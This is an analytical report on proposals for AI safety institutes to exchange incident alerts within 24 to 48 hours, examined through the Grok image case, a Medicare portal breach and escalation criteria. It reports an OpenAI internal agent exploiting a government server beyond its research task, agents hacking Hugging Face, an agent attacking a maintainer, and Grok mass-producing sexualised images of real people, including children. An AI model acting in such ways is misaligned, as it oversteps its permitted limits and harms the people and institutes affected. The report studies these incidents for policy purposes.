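# A rapid-response network of AI safety institutes: proposals for exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours

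## The proposal and the institutes it would connect

In the proposed rapid-response network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI would warn each other within a day or two when an AI system does harm across a border. Hodes (2026) proposed the network in *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an opinion article on the law and security site Just Security. As of December 2026, no such network exists. It would cover AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, though each law that uses the term defines it differently.

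### What an AI safety institute can do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces these institutes to April 2023, when the United Kingdom set up a taskforce on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) that later became the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, Japan followed in early 2024, and a second wave included Canada, India, Brazil and Israel.

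The British access rested on a promise, and most institutes still depend on such promises. They can test a model, publish the results and advise ministers, but most cannot order a company to hand over records, repair a model or take it offline. Some of their supporters wanted it this way. KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, argues for a German institute that would be an independent scientific body and expressly not a regulator.

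Several countries no longer use the word "safety" in their institute's name. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), while Canada and Singapore have kept "AI Safety Institute". Germany was late to create an institute, formally deciding to do so on June 8, 2026, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026). It had opened in Berlin by September 1, backed by the digital and interior ministries, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

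The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

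Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task matters for any alert system because many of the alerts that reached Washington would concern an American company, and some would come with a request for action.

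CAISSI is also small and unsettled. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An alert network needs a named office in every member state, staffed at all hours, to send and receive alerts, and it is not obvious that CAISSI could be that office today.

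### The Network they already have

The institutes already have a joint body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) traces it to the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the idea. The members founded it at their first meeting, in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, which is why some accounts date it to May and others to November. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they called themselves "technical organisations" and chose four priorities, none of which was incident response: research on risks, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries.

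In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the omission. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a renewed focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator at the same time.

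In its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026) lists the same ten members that founded it. Four are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three in Europe (the United Kingdom, France and the European Union), two in North America (the United States and Canada) and one in Africa (Kenya).

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published around the time of the Network's meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members. Germany and Italy, which were possible members in 2024, are not on the list, but it was published before the German institute opened.

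### What Hodes proposed

Just Security dates the article to March 10, 2026, and credits only Cyrus Hodes, though the text sometimes uses "we". Hodes founded AI Safety Connect, which Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes* describes as a "Track 1.5" diplomacy organisation. The term refers to meetings between officials and people outside government, in this case from AI companies and civil society.

Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), a shorter version of the article, appeared a few weeks earlier. It makes the same diagnosis, based on the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that produced sexualised images of real people, including children, but it does not propose a rapid-response network. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held between the two versions, that the world "urgently" needed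 something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The March article responds to that remark and argues for building something smaller first. Its plan is only four paragraphs long and is best read as a sketch.

Hodes's proposal centres on a standing network of institutes with "binding commitments" that would require them to share their data on an incident within 24 to 48 hours when an AI system caused harm across a border. Hodes names the institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and adds China.

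The major economies would also sign notification agreements, in pairs or in groups. Hodes compares these to nuclear hotlines and thinks they could start working within months, since they need no new treaty body. When a regulator in one country found a "systemic harm", its counterparts elsewhere would be legally required to respond as far as their domestic powers allow. Hodes suggests setting a minimum response duty that every signatory could meet whatever its own law.

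The plan needs both the data exchange and the notification agreements. With the exchange alone, the institutes would be well informed but mostly unable to act, so the agreements are needed to reach people with legal powers. By Hodes's account, those who acted on Grok included the governments of Malaysia and Indonesia, the British media regulator Ofcom, Brazil's chief prosecutor, the European Commission and California's attorney general. Of these, only the European Commission is also a founding member of the Network.

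Hodes proposes that the Network convene both arrangements, provided it properly integrates a Chinese counterpart. The OECD's AI Principles, which more than 50 countries have adopted, would serve as the common basis. Hodes wants to use them to get countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, so that companies gain less from choosing the most permissive jurisdiction.

This layer seems to do little for a 48-hour alert. Mutual recognition spares a developer from repeating a test in every country, but an official who receives an alert needs an agreed definition of an incident, an agreed format for reporting it, and some idea of what the sender wants done. The alert system could run without the principles, though they may help with the wider aim of common standards.

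Last comes an international AI agency on the IAEA pattern, which Hodes places at some later date, on top of these foundations.

### Why an operational layer first

Hodes argues for this order because AI systems run everywhere at once, while a regulator's authority stops at the border. Governments reacted to Grok within days, but each acted under its own law and on its own timetable, and none could act for the others. Hodes concludes that the failure was one of "infrastructure rather than political will". One existing network, the round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, serves only states that have joined the convention, and only for law enforcement. Connecting the existing institutes should be quicker than creating a new agency or a broad convention, which would take years.

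The last step is the most persuasive, though the history behind it is doubtful. Hodes speaks of a decade-long ratification process for the IAEA, but President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and its statute came into force in July 1957, less than four years later. Even so, four years is a long time in AI, and governments now would have to agree on much more than wanting an agency.

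The diagnosis is weaker because Hodes blames infrastructure, then writes a few paragraphs later that countries will regulate AI harms with different force because of legal culture and "political will". Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. A faster channel helps governments that would act alike if they had the same information at the same time, but it does much less when they know the facts and disagree about what to do. The minimum response duty has to address those disagreements.

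The network is Hodes's own idea, not a recommendation of the International AI Safety Report 2026, although the article opens with the report and quotes its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's office presents the report as a synthesis of evidence for policymakers. The highlights it released cover capabilities, adoption, deepfakes, biological misuse, cyberattacks and safeguards, but not a network of this kind.

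The proposed network would also have different members from the group that would convene it, so the plan involves more than giving an existing group one more task. Of the eight participants Hodes names, six belong to the Network, while India and China do not. The article leaves out Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea, which are members, although France would presumably have some part through the European Union. Somebody would have to negotiate the difference in membership.

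### Other calls for rapid response

*Safer together*, an article published on the OECD.AI site shortly before the 2024 San Francisco meeting, proposed the idea before Hodes added a deadline. It says the institutes could provide a "rapid international response mechanism" for AI failures and breaches by agreeing on protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication. Some institutes might specialise in incident response. Unlike Hodes, the article also warns that institutes that rely on each other for critical safety work are exposed if a political shift or diplomatic dispute ends the cooperation.

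*Safer together* compares three kinds of secretariat in some detail but sets no deadline, trigger or legal duty. Hodes proposes a deadline and a legal duty but says almost nothing about protocols or who would do the daily work. Hodes also offers a loose trigger, harm that crosses borders, but this would include nearly every incident involving a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. Neither text defines the data to be exchanged.

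*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports a consensus statement in which a group of scientists supported emergency preparedness agreements between domestic AI safety authorities. These would cover model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs fixed in advance. The scientists were worried about sudden danger from highly capable systems, which is very different from image abuse on a social network. The proposal names the kinds of commitment but leaves their terms to the agreements themselves.

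Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session at the India summit where speakers asked for transparent incident reporting and an international incident-response centre. Such a centre would be a new institution, which Hodes wants to postpone creating. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) gives a longer-term reason for collecting incident data. Governments that want "red lines", or limits that AI must never cross, need records of real incidents to decide where to set them and to enforce them.

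Several of these calls come from closely connected sources. *Safer together* draws on a report by The Future Society, a policy nonprofit that Hodes co-founded, according to Communications of the ACM. The India session ended with a call to meet again at the next AI Safety Connect event, which is Hodes's own series. The Future Society also contributed to the most detailed work on the missing trigger, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), which proposes escalation criteria, the tests that decide whether an incident should go to other states at all. These connections don't make the idea worse, but they do make the number of calls poor evidence of how many governments want it.

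### Two different messages

Much of the writing on AI incidents uses "reporting" for two different acts. A developer report is a notice from an AI company to a government, while an incident alert is a notice from one state's institute or authority to another's. The two rest on different law, and each needs its own reporting clock, which is a deadline and the event that starts it.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers report incidents to a government agency, with no role for foreign institutes. Providers would first work out which events count as incidents. When one occurred, they would promptly notify the agency, which would take steps to contain it. Afterwards, the providers would strengthen their own security.

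Hodes's plan for incident alerts begins where that chain ends, and its time limit of 24 to 48 hours applies to states. Hodes complains that the leading AI companies lack standard protocols for reporting serious incidents, but the plan would not require them to report. An alert can still start without a company's help if a regulator, a victim or a journalist notices the harm first, as people did with Grok.

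Other incidents are much less visible to outsiders. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses a breach that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026, and attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, running on its models during an internal test. No rule between states could have got that fact to a foreign institute within 48 hours, because only OpenAI knew it and OpenAI had no duty to tell its own government. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are even harder for such a rule to cover, because often nobody outside the developer knows that anything happened.

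## Two incidents that show where time and authority were missing

Hodes built the proposal on the Grok case, in which governments knew about the harm almost at once but had trouble stopping it. Three months after the article appeared, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. That incident tests the plan against a different problem, because the government had every power it needed over its own website, but OpenAI did not tell it about the breach for 83 days.

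### What Grok produced

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photos, asking Grok to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the altered pictures publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

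Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on the method. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their cautious estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000, also counted images of men and children, and estimated 65%, or just over three million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

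People have come to repeat that last figure with more certainty than the estimate supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center extrapolated its number, and its definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, so that definition is probably broader than the criminal one.

The hourly rate of about 6,700 comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who tracked the account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and counted sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports her count and says other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. The account's peak was probably higher than 6,700, since 1.8 million images in nine days averages more than 8,000 an hour.

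Discovering this took no special access. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 of Grok's images between December 25 and January 1 and published its findings online on January 5 in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and a vision model classified 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Simple requests worked, so users had not needed tricks to get round safeguards.

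### What governments did

France and India moved first, both on January 2. French authorities opened an investigation after two members of parliament raised the matter, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). India's IT ministry ordered X to stop the images and audit how Grok handles prompts, and gave it 72 hours to report back, as Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy* describes. X later blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources cited in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026).

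Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8. According to Marketing-Interactive, X's two replies relied on users to report bad images, and the regulator decided that this did not address the risks built into the tool. At least one victim's experience supports the regulator's view. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Star, that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and never got a response.

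Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and demanded an explanation by January 9. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On January 8, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year. On January 26, it opened a formal inquiry under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

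California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14 and also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised images or face legal action. Hodes gives no date for the letter or the Brazilian demand.

On January 8, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which cut the volume but meant that people could still buy access. By January 15 it had announced two further measures, which LexisNexis reproduces. X would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It would also "geoblock" the creation of such images, refusing them to users in places where they are illegal.

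Hodes mentions only the geoblocking and concludes that xAI did the minimum required in each country. That seems fair for Grok's own app, but on X the company made a worldwide change, which had an effect. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual content in private, and on January 20 AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

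### Where the inquiries stand

The two blocks ended quickly. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after officials met X's representatives and the company confirmed it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia followed on February 1 and said it would keep checking X's measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

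The larger inquiries have lasted much longer. French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices on February 3 and summoned Musk for questioning, according to PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026). Musk did not appear on the scheduled date, April 20. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that by May 7 the case had gone to investigating judges, and the prosecutor had asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The case also covers matters unrelated to the images, including alleged abuse of X's algorithms.

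Ofcom's case is also still open, with no finding so far. Ofcom's October 14 update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the child-protection duties after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. The Commission has made no finding either. Vergnolle still treated its inquiry as undecided on December 3, the week a new EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle adds that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

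In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies that develop Grok on November 23, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. They allege that the companies presented the tool as safe when it was not, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok's website was still hosting such deepfakes months after xAI's pledges, and that the company removed them only after journalists had found them.

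### Infrastructure or political will

The dates give little reason to think that a faster channel between governments would have changed the outcome, which weakens Hodes's argument that missing infrastructure was to blame.

If India or France had sent an incident alert on January 2, the day they acted, a 48-hour deadline would have passed on January 4. Malaysia had already sent its first notice by then, and Ofcom contacted X on January 5. The alert would have given Britain perhaps one extra day, and would have concerned pictures that anyone could see on X.

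After that, governments with the same facts responded very differently, largely because their powers differ. Malaysia cut off Grok eight days after its first notice. Ofcom has to apply to a court to block a service, and Ofcom (2026) explains that the law sets a high bar for such orders. It also could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, as distinct from sharing it, became an offence in Britain only on February 6. In the United States the tool kept running with "limited government intervention", as Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described it on January 19.

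The European case fits Hodes's argument less well, because the EU already had a channel. Under the DSA, X must assess the risks of its own service every year. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none had assessed Grok, while one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission is now investigating whether X also failed to send it a special risk report before launching Grok's features on the platform, according to the statement quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). If X did fail, then Europe had a legal duty that should have produced a warning before the images appeared, and the gap was in enforcement, which is much closer to a problem of political will than of infrastructure.

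Hodes's position still has a good defence, which starts with the evidence. Malaysia lifted its block based on what X had confirmed, but three days earlier AI Forensics had still been able to get sexualised images out of Grok. That does not prove that X misled Malaysia, since X may have applied tighter limits there than in Europe. An AI safety institute could have checked in an afternoon by running the same test through a Malaysian connection, and testing safeguards is what these institutes are for. Ofcom arranged its own audit of how X and Grok behave, but only for February and March, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Regulators could also have compared the answers X was giving each of them in the same week.

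The governments of Malaysia and Indonesia, which acted most forcefully, would have been outside the exchange because neither country belongs to the Network or appears on Hodes's list of participants.

A joint demand with a single deadline might also have helped. X faced a 72-hour deadline from India, a January 9 deadline from Britain and a five-day deadline from Brazil, and it could deal with each country separately. A joint demand would have made that harder. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so bringing the worldwide restriction forward by even three days would have prevented a great deal of harm. It is hard to know whether a joint demand would have achieved this, because several of the deadlines fell close together anyway and X announced the restriction within days of the first two blocks.

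The minimum response duty could not include blocking a service, since regulators such as Ofcom cannot do that on their own. It could include ordering the company to preserve its records, asking it an agreed set of questions, and passing on the answers where the law allows. Such a duty would have drawn in governments that did very little and given investigators better evidence, but it would not have directly removed any images. In the Grok case, then, better infrastructure would have helped mainly with checking X's fixes, and much less with raising the alarm.

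### The Medicare breach

The second incident was invisible from outside. On November 23, 2026, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, used them to reconstruct the incident almost hour by hour.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 am eastern Australian time on Friday, June 19, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some accounts give the date as June 18, probably because it was still June 18 in San Francisco.

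The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, while reviewing what the company described as billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began looking for misbehaviour by its models after the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

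The message finally went out at 2:42 am on September 10, to an inbox where members of the public can send security tips to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found it during a daily sweep of the inbox at 2:12 pm on Friday, September 11. After the weekend, on Tuesday, September 15, the agency confirmed that the weakness was real, rated the incident "low" in impact, and at 5:26 pm informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Services Australia took the portal offline about half an hour later.

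The ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the next day but could not get a call with the company's security team in San Francisco until September 22. Meanwhile, a member of the minister's staff had read that OpenAI was about to publish details of other incidents, and asked whether this one would be included. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

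Australia's AI Safety Institute was the last to become involved. At 4:24 pm on Saturday, September 19, a staffer in the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. It had not. McDonald explained that the agency had first focused on verifying and containing the breach, and offered to contact the institute the following week. The staffer suggested doing it on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". But the institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards. The prime minister's office also learned of the breach that day.

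| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who knew during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days at most | Apparently nobody |
| Internal record to email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days at least | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | September 10 to 11 | 35.5 hours | OpenAI |
| First reading to the ASD | September 11 to 15 | 4 days and 3 hours | OpenAI, Services Australia |
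| The ASD to the AI Safety Institute | September 15 to 19 | Just under 4 days | OpenAI, Services Australia, the ASD |

The whole chain took 92 days. OpenAI's email marks the end of the first 83, or nine-tenths of the total.

### Which delays an exchange would have shortened

Taken literally, a 24-to-48-hour exchange between institutes would not have shortened any of these five intervals, because institutes can only exchange what they know, and the Australian institute heard about the breach only at the end. The exchange could have helped other countries after that. An alert within 48 hours would have reached them by September 21, about three days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. This assumes that Australia was willing to share news it was still trying to keep quiet, and that an incident its own officials had rated "low" would have met the escalation criteria.

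The result would have been different if an American body had known first. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report to the American institute and had done so on August 12, and the institute had passed the report on within 48 hours. Australia would have known by August 14, 27 days before the email and 36 days before the news actually reached its institute. This is the best case for the rapid-response proposal in either incident, but it depends entirely on a duty for developers to report, which the proposal does not include.

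There is no sign that anyone in Washington knew first. Information Age's timeline mentions no American agency up to the evening of September 19. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said it had notified "the organizations", which suggests that it went directly to the owners of the affected websites.

The last nine days of delay arose inside Australia, which could have shortened them on its own with two fairly ordinary measures. The email sat unread for 35.5 hours, about three-quarters of a 48-hour limit. A point of contact staffed at all hours would have removed most of that delay, and a standing instruction to inform the AI Safety Institute would have removed several more days. A network would add some pressure to adopt these measures, since every member would need such a point of contact to join.

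No reporting rule could have helped during the first 54 days, because neither side had noticed the breach. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The Australian review

When Albanese announced the breach, the government set up an urgent review by a taskforce and a forensic investigation supported by the ASD. The taskforce will consider whether the government's procedures suit cyber incidents that involve AI, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether Australian law is fit for purpose now that AI systems can do such things. On September 29 OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. Of the two bodies, only the government's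 is a review of the breach by someone other than the company.

The government's taskforce does not appear to have published any conclusions as of early December 2026, and it has at least one apparent discrepancy to resolve. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agent's contact with three other websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The tabled documents record that the agent had tried to get non-public data from that institute and failed. Both statements can be true if the site blocked the attempt, but a failed attempt is a near miss, and an alert system that ignored it would have missed the first warning that the agent was looking for a way in.

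The breach has also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. If that law requires developers to report such incidents promptly, and Australia can enforce it against a company in San Francisco, it would address delays like the 29 days in which OpenAI had a record of the breach and Australia did not.

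## What would set off an alert

Hodes wants the institutes to exchange data "whenever an AI harm crosses borders". This trigger sets no minimum for the harm, so it is far too broad for chatbots used all over the world. It would also miss events that governments would badly want to hear about. If a thief copied the files of a dangerous model, the institutes would have no duty to share data until somebody used the files to cause harm. "Crosses borders" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people in two countries are harmed, or only that the company is in one country and the victim in another. The Medicare breach would qualify only in the second sense. The notification agreements have a different trigger, a "systemic harm" that a regulator identifies, which Hodes does not define either.

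The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the summary by Gomez and Machado. It proposes eight escalation criteria and tries them out on ten incidents.

### What existing definitions count

Any such criteria have to work alongside existing definitions, which disagree about whether an incident requires actual harm. Gomez and colleagues summarise the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an AI hazard. The OECD counts near misses as hazards because its experts could not reliably tell them apart from other events that caused no harm.

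The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. Its "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Apart from a death, the Act gives an official nothing to count when deciding how bad "serious" is.

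California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, caused either by the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or by a loss of control over it. The third is a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

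These definitions left out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now calls that veto a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

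An incident can also be defined without reference to harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers explain, before releasing a system, why it does not endanger national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This is a good way to catch warning signs, but it works only if the developer has made such an argument. Developers would have to make one before public release, so there might not have been one for an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

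### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues arrange their criteria as a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means calling for an international response, "alert" means passing on information or asking for technical help, and "discard" means keeping the case within the country. Under Hodes's plan, both "escalate" and "alert" would mean sending an incident alert to other states, but only "escalate" would mean asking them to act together.

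An official would work through these steps in order:

1. AI causation. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If the link is unclear, the case stays in the process while officials look for better evidence. They drop it only when they are fairly confident that AI played no part.
2. Scope. Does the case fall in an excluded field, such as defence? Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but the step allows for laws that have them, including the AI Act.
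3. Immediate triggers. Three events lead straight to "escalate", before anyone has confirmed harm. They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the uncontained theft of the weights of a model that would greatly help people to misuse it; and a developer's lack of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system.
4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? The cause can be technical, such as the same model or dataset (within about 30 days), contextual, such as a similar use or group of users (60 days), or a capability, meaning that the same behaviour appears in different models (90 days). If there is a match, officials assess the incidents together and add up the harm.
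5. Harm. Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and how severe is it on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic)? Level 4 or 5 in any one category leads to "escalate".
6. Cross-border spread. Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to "escalate". So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it needs action abroad. Otherwise, spreading harm leads to "alert".
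7. Irreversibility. Has an incident that is no longer spreading left permanent damage with consequences for other countries? An example would be a corrupted financial dataset on which their systems rely. If so, the result is "escalate".
8. Near miss. Did people narrowly avoid harm of Level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen to other developers or in other countries? If both answers are yes, the result is "alert". Everything else ends in "discard".

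The immediate triggers are modeled on public health practice. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, list a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that a country must report however mild the outbreak looks. A short list like this is quick to apply and hard to dispute, and it would be the easiest part of the framework for a network to adopt.

The cross-border step is the weakest because, like Hodes's phrase, it ignores severity. A case that falls short of Level 4 moves on to this step, where confirmed harm in two countries leads to "escalate" even if the harm is trivial. The nuclear rules also ignore severity. A state must notify the IAEA of any accident whose radiation could reach another country, and the seven-level scale of nuclear events is used only to inform the public. That works because radiation seldom crosses a border, whereas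 a faulty chatbot update reaches dozens of countries on the day of its release. Requiring at least Level 3 harm at this step would remove most of the trivial cases.

### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues ran ten real cases through the flowchart. Nine came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on media reports. For each case, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then altered some of the facts to see when the result would change.

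| Incident | Result | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
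| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI causation |
| Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI causation |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Russian-linked websites plant disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |

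Some results depended on a single fact. The Indian case would have gone straight to "escalate" if investigators had confirmed that an AI system helped with the ricin. The Moltbook case would have too if criminals, rather than security researchers, had found the database and used its 1.5 million access tokens to move money.

The framework worked best for separate, serious events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well for the Russian cases. Investigators linked some of those incidents months or years after they happened, when the time windows had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors made the links, and most of the incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI company's systems.

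The severity scale worked least well for psychological harm. It suits countable harms, such as deaths or financial losses, but has no level for humiliation or emotional dependence. It also doesn't rate harm to a child as worse than the same harm to an adult. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for such cases.

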